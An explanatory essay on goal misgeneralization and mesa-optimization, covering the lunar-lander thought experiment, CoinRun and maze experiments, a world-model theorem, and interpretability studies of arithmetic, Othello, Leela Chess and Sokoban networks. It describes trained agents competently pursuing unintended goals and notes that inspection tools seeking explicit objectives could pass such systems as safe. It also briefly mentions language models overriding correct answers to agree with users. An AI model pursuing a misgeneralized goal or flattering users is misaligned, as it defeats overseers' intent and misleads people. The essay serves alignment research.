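Matthew Barnett, who doubts that humans pass the internal test for an optimizer, also described a system that could competently do the wrong thing with no internal search. It is a simulated lunar lander that has learned to touch down on a landing pad. A pad is really any patch of ground between two flags, but in training the pad was always red as well. The lander has picked up three rules:

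- if red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%;
- if red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right one at 45%;
- if red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander steers smoothly into the crater. It does not compare landing sites or predict where a burn will take it.

Barnett thought that systems built this way could become very capable. The outer rules could call complicated subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines might search, but the failure would still come from an outer rule that applied in the wrong situation.

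Hubinger replied in the comments that this system was an optimizer whose objective depends on its situation. He considered such piecewise objectives natural, and thought researchers could understand one fairly easily by looking inside the system. He also expected that a system would need optimization to have abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was uncertain. He was more worried about an objective that changed in a feedback loop with the system's own search.

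Barnett answered that one can invent an objective for anything. A person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails is following a conditional instruction, and an objective function adds nothing to that description. The lander also illustrates his worry about tools that look inside systems for an explicit objective. Such a tool would find none in the lander and might pass it as safe.

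The simple lander shows Barnett's main point, that a system can competently pursue an unintended target without search, but it does not show that rules alone can reach dangerous levels of ability, the point on which he and Hubinger disagree. Another participant pointed out that humans evolved to search over actions, and asked why they would have done so if collections of heuristics worked equally well.

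Behaviour at the crater also can't show whether the rules or a planner is flying the lander, because a planner with the objective "land on red" would go to the same place. A change in the dynamics might show which it is. If the left thruster lost half its power, the rules would command the same percentages as before and the lander would drift left, while a planner with an updated model would compensate.

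### Trained networks that reach the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of such failures in trained neural networks. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs past enemies and obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

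*Goal misgeneralization* is a failure in which a system keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. In a *capability* failure, by contrast, the game character dies or gets stuck. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" makes the distinction precise with Orseau and colleagues' method for calculating the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. In a small grid, that probability was over 99.9% for a policy that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved.

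In another of their games, which Barnett had suggested, an agent collects keys to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held. That mistake looks more like a response to the appearance of a key than a plan to use one, although a planner that misread the display could make it too.

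The training method used two learned functions, a *critic* that predicted future reward and a policy that learned to choose actions the critic rated well. The two did not learn the same mistaken goal. The critic gave its highest values next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic's cached values had helped shape the policy but no longer predicted what it would do.

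Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where a piece of cheese had always been in the upper right corner, more variety was needed. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

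These results do not show that the networks contained an optimizer with the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work does not demonstrate it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a training method meant to prevent these failures. Minimax regret training tries to minimize the largest *regret*, which is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. To check whether low scores came from a wrong goal rather than incompetence, the researchers also scored each policy on the unintended goal, which they had never used in training. Where policies did poorly on the intended goal, they did well enough on the unintended one to suggest that they were still capable.

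In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether the wrong goal could be predicted. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents trained on one goal object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one object and then another. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 combinations that included a new colour and new shapes. Training had never required a choice between objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

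Instead, their preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of reaching A before B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

An option whose score leads another's by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen over it, and a lead of 2 raises that to 88%. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, so the model predicts that the agent will choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the pairs left out.

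The agents' training history explained much of the pattern. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result significantly. Brown and Young also built a model with a few variables that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals.

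Shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A general rule about which features networks favour is therefore a poor basis for predicting one system's preferences. Brown and Young's approach is more promising because it is based on the particular agent's training, though they have tried it only in small mazes.

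Like other measures of behaviour, these scores don't show whether a network searches for a route to its preferred object or only reacts more strongly to some shapes than to others.

### What an agent with many goals must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode an accurate model of its environment's dynamics. A rule flexible enough to achieve that range of goals must therefore contain such a model.

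The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change. The agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", and can offer alternatives. The *depth* n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

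In the proof, an investigator extracts the model by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does. Suppose the investigator wants to know the probability that pushing a certain door opens it. The investigator gives the agent a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways: push the door ten times and have it open at most r times, or push it ten times and have it open more than r times. The agent has to commit to one, and the investigator can tell from its actions which it has chosen.

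If the true probability is 0.7, an optimal agent bets on "more than r" for every r up to 6. That bet wins 65% of the time at r = 6 but would win only 38% at r = 7, so the agent switches to "at most r" there. An investigator who sees the switch at 7 can conclude, without seeing the door, that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range is about 0.01 wide. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the full set of probabilities.

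An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. For a true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.053 for depth 201. Agents that can handle longer sequences of sub-goals must therefore encode a more accurate model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model even though their agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to cover partial observability, randomness, and less general agents.

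The theorem does not cover a policy with one fixed goal. Its proof depends on changing the goal and seeing when the action changes, and a policy for winning at chess has no input for another goal. Similarly, the regulator's multiplier is optimal for more than one combination of rudder and costs, so nobody could work out the dynamics from it alone.

Richens and colleagues prove separately that goals concerning only the next step are not enough either. An agent with one push to get a door open only needs to know which of two doors is more likely to open. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50.

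Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that a general agent needs the information in a model, but it doesn't follow that the agent plans. They say that the theorem proves that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that only looked up its actions in an enormous table, with the right action listed for every goal, state and stage of progress, would meet the theorem's conditions.

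An agent that can pursue new goals may not be able to handle new dynamics. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one, which says that adapting to enough changes in an environment requires a model of cause and effect, a more demanding requirement. If two lights always come on together, an agent can plan around them without knowing which controls the other, but it needs to know this once an electrician disconnects one of them.

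### Whether a cheap change of goal defines an optimizer

One proposal defines an optimizer by how easily its goal can change. A system qualifies if, for each of a very wide variety of other objectives, a short and concrete change would make it do unusually well at that objective. "Short" means much shorter than a description of a new system for the objective. A human qualifies, because a change in what someone cares about would redirect all their abilities. A toaster doesn't, because no small change would make it good at manufacturing paper clips.

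This criterion sensibly classifies many of the cases that are difficult for the other definitions. The tree search for tic-tac-toe qualifies, at least for objectives within the game, because a new objective only requires changing the scores for finished games. The table of 627 moves does not qualify, because a new objective may require changes throughout the table. The criterion also does not require a system to compare candidates, so it can include a solver that calculates its answer in one step.

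The criterion works only if it excludes changes made by optimizing again. "Solve the game again with the scores reversed" is a very short description of how to correct the table, and "train it further with a different reward" is an equally short one for a neural network. If those changes count, almost every trainable rule is an optimizer.

The range of objectives a system can be given also matters. The lander is easy to redirect from one colour to another, since replacing "red" with "blue" in its rules sends it to blue ground, but no such edit would make it save fuel. A thermostat can be set to many targets, but all of them are temperatures. A system that stores predictions of future states can adjust to any change of reward along familiar paths. How widely a goal can vary is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much variety is enough.

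The proposed criterion might also admit a huge collection of separate methods, one for each objective, with a switch to choose among them, as its author recognized. If the goals have enough steps, Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to such a collection, which would then have to encode a model of its environment but might still not search. The criterion is useful for identifying systems that someone could redirect, but it does not establish how they work internally.

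How easily a system can be given another goal is a poor test of how dangerous it is. The same author imagined an alien drone that takes over worlds purely by reflex. Nobody could easily give the drone another goal, so it would not count as an optimizer, but it would still be dangerous.

### Predicting the failures of a system of heuristics

If a system searches with a known objective and a known model, an engineer can predict how it will respond to a change by running the same calculation. This method doesn't work for a system of heuristics, and describing such a system by its training objective, such as "get the coin", is accurate only while the features its rules respond to remain correlated with that objective.

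An engineer can look for those features by separating things that always occurred together in training. In CoinRun, the coin, the wall and the right-hand end of the level were in the same place, so an agent with perfect scores could have been responding to any of them. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not mainly following it. Making the wall passable then showed whether the agent was going to the wall or just going right. Each test distinguishes only between explanations that someone has thought of, and a complicated environment may contain many others.

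Millidge expected amortized systems to stay near their training data. In one sense the CoinRun agents did, since they repeated the behaviour that had earned reward, but this became dangerous where the behaviour no longer fitted. Their failures were also orderly, which makes them easier to predict than random errors but potentially more harmful. A lander that descends gently into a crater may look normal until it lands, while one that tumbles out of control when the pad is blue gives an obvious warning.

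Correcting a planner's objective in one place should change its behaviour everywhere, but in a system of heuristics, a correction for one situation may leave the old response intact in others, as it did in Hardwick's participants when they had to hurry. An engineer who retrains such a system should therefore repeat the original tests under less favourable conditions, including tighter limits on time or computation where these affect which part of the system responds.

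A planner with the wrong objective can be more dangerous than a system that follows fixed rules, because it can work around obstacles. If someone blocks the way to the red crater, a planner with a good model looks for another route, while the three-rule lander keeps firing its thrusters in the same direction. How much this limits a large network depends on how many obstacles its rules already cover, and the experiments with mazes and simple video games are too small to show how many that is.

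## What trained networks compute inside

A chess network that plays at master strength in one forward pass could be matching patterns or working through some of the moves that would follow, and its games would look the same either way. Researchers test which it is doing by changing its internal activity and recording how its answer changes. Some of the networks studied this way hold collections of simple rules, and others look ahead. The best-studied chess network does both, and the two sometimes conflict.

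### Arithmetic from many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how language models answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Their main example, Llama3-8B, reads every number up to 1,000 as a single unit, or *token*, so it can't work through the digits as a schoolchild would. It produces the answer in one forward pass.

They used *activation patching* to find the parts of the network that matter. An activation is a number that a component computes during a forward pass. A researcher runs the network on "21 + 17 =" and saves its activations, then runs it on "226 − 68 =" but overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If the network becomes much less likely to answer 158, that component was carrying information the answer depended on.

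Patching identified a few attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention operation within a layer. These heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then produce the answer there. Nikankin and colleagues confirmed this by *probing*, or training a small separate classifier to predict something from a network's activations. Their probes predicted the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onward.

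In those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce most of the model's accuracy. When one of these neurons is active, it adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output. The *logit lens* shows which answers' scores that pattern raises, by passing it directly to the network's last step, which turns activity into a score for each possible next token. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

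Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into five types:

- *range* neurons respond when an input or the result lies in some interval;
- *modulo* neurons respond to a remainder, such as an even first number;
- *pattern* neurons respond to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place;
- *identical-operand* neurons respond when both numbers are the same, and in subtraction they favour 0;
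- *multi-result* neurons, which occur only in division, favour a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

Such rules can produce an exact answer. In a simplified example, three neurons respond to 226 − 68, and each adds 1 to the score of every answer in its own set.

| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
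| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each rule favours many numbers, but only 158 satisfies all three. The method resembles tallying clues.

To check that the rules produce the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. Other rules still supported the right answer, which kept accuracy from falling to zero. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer left almost no correct answers. The model's errors seem to come from weak rules rather than missing ones. Problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

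This result is indirect evidence against the argument that training favours short programs. Subtraction by columns is a short, exact procedure, yet training produced thousands of specialized neurons instead. Saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training show no sign of an earlier method that the rules replaced. The evidence is indirect because column subtraction is not a search. Nikankin and colleagues also note that a model with one token per digit might learn a different method, and they cite small networks, trained only on modular addition, that did learn a mathematical algorithm.

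### A board worked out square by square

In the board game Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it between two of their own. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from the move lists of random games. It never receives a picture of the board, but earlier researchers had found by probing that its activations contain the state of every square. When they edited those activations, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the edited board.

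*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examines how the network computes the board state and finds many rules that each cover a small area. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the error.

Other neurons recognize arrangements of discs that make a move legal. The game has 1,036 such arrangements, and the study found 610 neurons that identify groups of them almost perfectly. "Clock neurons" respond to the number of moves played so far, which is useful because a corner, for instance, cannot be a legal move in the first few turns.

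About one in 10,000 of the network's top predictions is an illegal move, whereas a short conventional program would make no mistakes. One would expect such occasional errors from rules that are usually right. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* concludes that the network probably relies on independent rules, but does not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

One reader of the study objected that an algorithm run in parallel can look like a collection of rules. A conventional program checks for legal moves by looping over squares and directions. If a network makes all the checks at once, only the separate checks are visible. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. For the 1,036 arrangements it can, since they all follow from the definition of a legal move. Another reader pointed out that the obvious way to work out the board, updating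 it after every move, takes up to 60 sequential steps. The network has only eight layers, so local rules may be close to the best it can do.

Even if a set of rules has a short description, the network may not use that description. The table of 627 tic-tac-toe moves can also be described briefly, by the search that filled it in, but looking up a move in the table does not run that search.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

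Unlike subtraction or listing legal moves, playing chess often requires considering what will happen later. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. The version studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can change what it has computed about one square and leave the others alone.

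Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where simple rules would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept only those that the full Leela network could solve but a smaller, weaker one could not, about 22,500 in all. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

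For each puzzle they made a second version by changing one detail, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, because patterns that the weaker network recognizes could not explain the difference. Then they patched activations from the changed position into the original one, a single square and layer at a time, and measured the drop in the *log odds* of the correct move:

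log odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds Leela gives the first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. The square where the first move lands and the square that differs between the two versions also matter, for obvious reasons. Among the remaining 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to take the probability from 50% to 37%.

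Jenner and colleagues also found one way this information moves between squares. Each attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that control how much information passes between squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. In a head called L12H12, one weight carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

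Some heads follow how a particular piece moves. A "knight head", for instance, connects squares a knight's move apart. In the rook puzzle, the researchers blocked information from leaving h4 through the rook heads, while leaving the network able to evaluate the rook's move to h4. Across the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is hard to explain if the network has merely learned that h4 is important in such positions, because it would then not especially need information about the squares a rook on h4 would attack.

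Finally, a probe given the first move's square predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. A probe alone would be weaker evidence. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that a probe for king safety might really be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which tends to change with it. Patching and blocking showed that Leela uses information from the square the probe identified.

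These results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead, since information about a later move affects the present one. They are not evidence that it searches over alternatives, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares it with others.

The choice of puzzles also limits the result. The selected puzzles make up 2.5% of the original set, and Leela may rely on patterns alone in ordinary positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere, so Leela may have some mechanism specialized for sacrifices.

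### Longer lines and alternatives

A follow-up study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), supports that suspicion. Cruz grouped puzzles by whether successive moves landed on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the player then moved to a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. In longer puzzles, another head, L12H17, seemed to play a similar role, mainly when the line did not end in checkmate.

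Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, the player's fourth. The evidence at that distance is thin because the probe's accuracy was low, though better than on a random network. The attention head L12H12 carried information from the third, fifth or seventh move, as long as the squares followed the same pattern of captures. Because it works the same way at several distances, this head is more general than a memory of particular combinations.

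To look for alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Daniel Filan had proposed a similar test in AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024). He suggested that if a network plans to checkmate with a knight, and a researcher makes it rule out the knight's later move, it should switch to a checkmate with the rook. Jenner replied that there was little evidence on this.

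Of these studies, Cruz's comes closest to that test, but its result has a simpler explanation. The probabilities of the moves must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability. Suppose both first moves have a score of 2, which gives each a probability of 50%. If patching lowers the knight's score to 1, the rook's probability rises to 73%, although the rook's line hasn't changed. Two separate pattern detectors, each supporting its own move, would produce the same effect. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish with certainty between true planning and sophisticated pattern matching.

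Whether this counts as search also depends on the definition. If each line's score reflects what would happen later, and the network favours the line with the higher score, it evaluates two candidates and picks one. This is a very small search under the definition in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*.

### Solutions that the network discards

Leela may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to read off the move Leela would play if it stopped after any given layer. Its playing strength rises unevenly across the layers, from an Elo rating of 993 after layer 5 to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 at the output.

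The preferred move can change completely from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours a check, and layer 12 favours a quiet move with a rook. Only the final output selects the winning knight sacrifice.

In other puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move highest but the output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using almost the same selection rules as Jenner's group, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Most involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move that its policy ranks first.

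The look-ahead itself seems to work in these positions. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore supported the right move, but something else outweighed it. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first until the last feed-forward layer.

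Sandmann and colleagues suspected a preference for safe play. Using Stockfish 8's hand-written formulas for features such as king safety and threats, they found that Leela's later layers increasingly favour safer moves. They then *steered* the network by adding a chosen direction to its activations during the forward pass. The direction that worked best made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on a general set of 10,000, and recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

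This is causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But with steering, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than release solutions the network has already found. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a general push towards aggressive play helps whether or not the look-ahead has found the winning move. On the general set, the steered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

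Leela's preference for safety is probably a good rule for ordinary games that carries over to rare positions where it fails. The training target does not favor safety in these positions. With enough tree search, the full engine still finds the winning moves, but it needs more search than it would if the policy came from the second-to-last layer.

In Leela, look-ahead is one influence on the final scores, alongside preferences that respond only to the current position. If the whole network were a single search for winning moves, it would play any checkmate it found. A researcher who found the look-ahead and assumed that it controlled the output would predict the wrong move in every forgotten puzzle.

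Language models may have a similar weakness. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Halawi and others in which models given false examples held correct answers in their middle layers, but later layers overrode them. Research from 2026 by Wang and others found that a tendency to agree with the user had the same effect. Neither study establishes that the models found the correct answers by search. It is still unknown whether solutions to mathematical problems get lost in this way.

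### Plans in Sokoban

The clearest claim that a network plans internally comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, and a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, so a good first push depends on where the box has to go later.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a type of network called DRC. It is *model-free*, which means its designers gave it no explicit model of how the warehouse works, unlike MuZero, which plans with a learned model. Training may still lead a model-free network to represent the effects of its actions.

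Bush and colleagues chose concepts that would be useful for planning and looked for them in the activations of a model-free agent's network. They report that the network forms plans for pushing boxes to their targets, and that changing these plans changes what the agent does. The intervention matters, since a probe might predict a route only because the present position makes that route likely. If a researcher replaces an internal plan to push a box left with a plan to push it up, and the agent then pushes it up, it must be using the plan. They describe this as the first evidence, beyond behaviour alone, that a model-free agent can learn to plan internally.

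Unlike Leela's network, DRC is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly. This makes planning easier to learn, because DRC can learn an operation such as "extend the route by one square" once and repeat it, whereas an ordinary transformer needs a separate copy in every layer that uses it.

Recurrence also lets a network compute for longer before it acts. Arthur Guez and colleagues, who introduced DRC in 2019, found that it solved more levels when it ran for extra steps before its first move. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Mohammad Taufeeque and Adam Gleave reported in 2024 that such a network often makes pointless moves at the start of a level, and makes fewer when given extra steps of computation. They concluded that it had learned to use these moves to gain computing time, even though every move carried a small penalty. A system that only looked up stored responses would not benefit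 from the extra computation.

A network could form a plan without comparing alternatives, for example by building a single route square by square. Altering the plan shows that it guides the agent's actions, but not how many other plans the network discarded.

### Scoring the predictions from 2022

The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted in 2022 that trained networks would contain heuristics mixed with fragments of search. Its specific predictions have fared as follows.

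| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Networks trained on knapsack problems use heuristics and do not rediscover dynamic programming | None of these studies tests it |
| Networks trained on chess do not apply one search procedure over and over | Mostly supported |
| Networks trained on mazes do not do so either | Mixed, from related tasks |
| GPT-3's chess moves come mostly from learned heuristics | Not tested |
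| GPT-3 uses different circuits for chess and Go | Not tested, with weak indirect support |

The chess prediction has the most support so far. If Leela applied one search procedure repeatedly, successive layers should work through a line of play one move at a time. Instead, L12H12 carries information from several distances within a single layer, and different heads matter in different kinds of position. The essay also predicted that a network would leave out familiar steps, and Jenner and colleagues found that the opponent's reply had much less effect than the player's next move. They suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of their puzzles. This assessment is provisional because the heads that follow the movements of pieces occur throughout the network, and nobody has worked out the full algorithm.

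The closest evidence about mazes from a transformer comes from Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), who trained a small transformer to find paths through trees. Jenner and colleagues describe the result as an interpretable reasoning algorithm, and Sandmann and colleagues call it search, so it counts against the prediction. But a tree has only one path between any two points, so a network can trace that path back from the goal without comparing routes, which it could not do in a maze with loops. The Sokoban network is also evidence that training can produce planning, although the essay's argument was about networks that run each layer only once.

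The arithmetic results fit the essay's general expectation, but they leave the knapsack prediction open because they don't test whether a network would build a list of best totals. They slightly support the prediction about chess and Go. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were unique to it, and a model that uses partly separate neurons for adding and subtracting may well use separate ones for two board games.

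*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, also from 2022, guessed that AlphaZero's policy network was not searching. Its author was less sure of this than about other systems, because the network had learned to imitate a search. The Leela results make it hard to defend the strongest form of that guess, that such a network holds only immediate responses to the board. They don't settle whether the network evaluates enough candidates to count as searching in the essay's sense.

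### Telling a search from a rule that stores its result

A rule that encodes the result of a search can contain information about later moves. If a knight sacrifice on g6 usually works because of a rook on h4, a network trained on search results may learn to check h4 whenever it considers the sacrifice. To tell whether the network searches, we therefore need to know how the parts of its calculation depend on one another, not just that h4 affects its choice.

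Tic-tac-toe illustrates the difference. When X holds two opposite corners and O holds the centre, an O move to a corner loses to X's blocking reply. Suppose a network playing O correctly takes a side square instead, and a researcher can edit its activations.

| Edit | If it searches | If it compares cached values | If it follows a rule for this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the score of the corner to +1 | It plays the corner | It plays the corner | It has no such score to raise |
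| Make X's blocking reply unavailable | The corner's score rises, and it plays the corner | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

Raising the score tests whether the network compares options, but not whether it works out their consequences when it chooses. Testing that requires removing the reply. The same edit should work in many positions, including some unlike those in training. If it doesn't, the network might have two separate rules, one for when the block is possible and one for when it is not.

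Unfamiliar positions help for the same reason. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, a project on transformers that solve mazes, suggests the example of Chess960. Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces, so memorized openings are of little use and players have to calculate from the start. Cruz proposes testing look-ahead on chess with slightly altered rules.

NicholasKees and janus propose looking for a separate component that specifies the search's target. If a network has a general search procedure, a researcher should be able to replace the target without changing the rest of the procedure. Success across a wide range of targets would be strong evidence of search. The test could miss a search that has only ever had one target, such as winning at chess, because training would have been less likely to produce a separate component for it.

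A failed test for search is hard to interpret. A network might search over something other than moves, such as the threats that any good plan has to answer, so a probe for candidate moves would find nothing. Or it might represent its candidates in a form that the probe can't detect.

In chess, the most useful evidence would show whether the network considers the opponent's replies. A player can find a combination by looking only at their own next moves, but has to consider replies to see why a tempting move fails. Neither Jenner's group nor Cruz found that patching the square of the opponent's reply had much effect of its own, although Cruz's probes could detect some information about it. Their puzzles were poorly suited to finding such an effect because, as Jenner and colleagues point out, a winning move does not become worse when the network fails to account for the opponent's best reply.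 A better test would use positions where Leela correctly avoids an attractive sacrifice because of a single reply. If removing information about that reply from inside the network made Leela play the sacrifice in many unrelated positions, it would be much harder to explain the original choice as a stored result.
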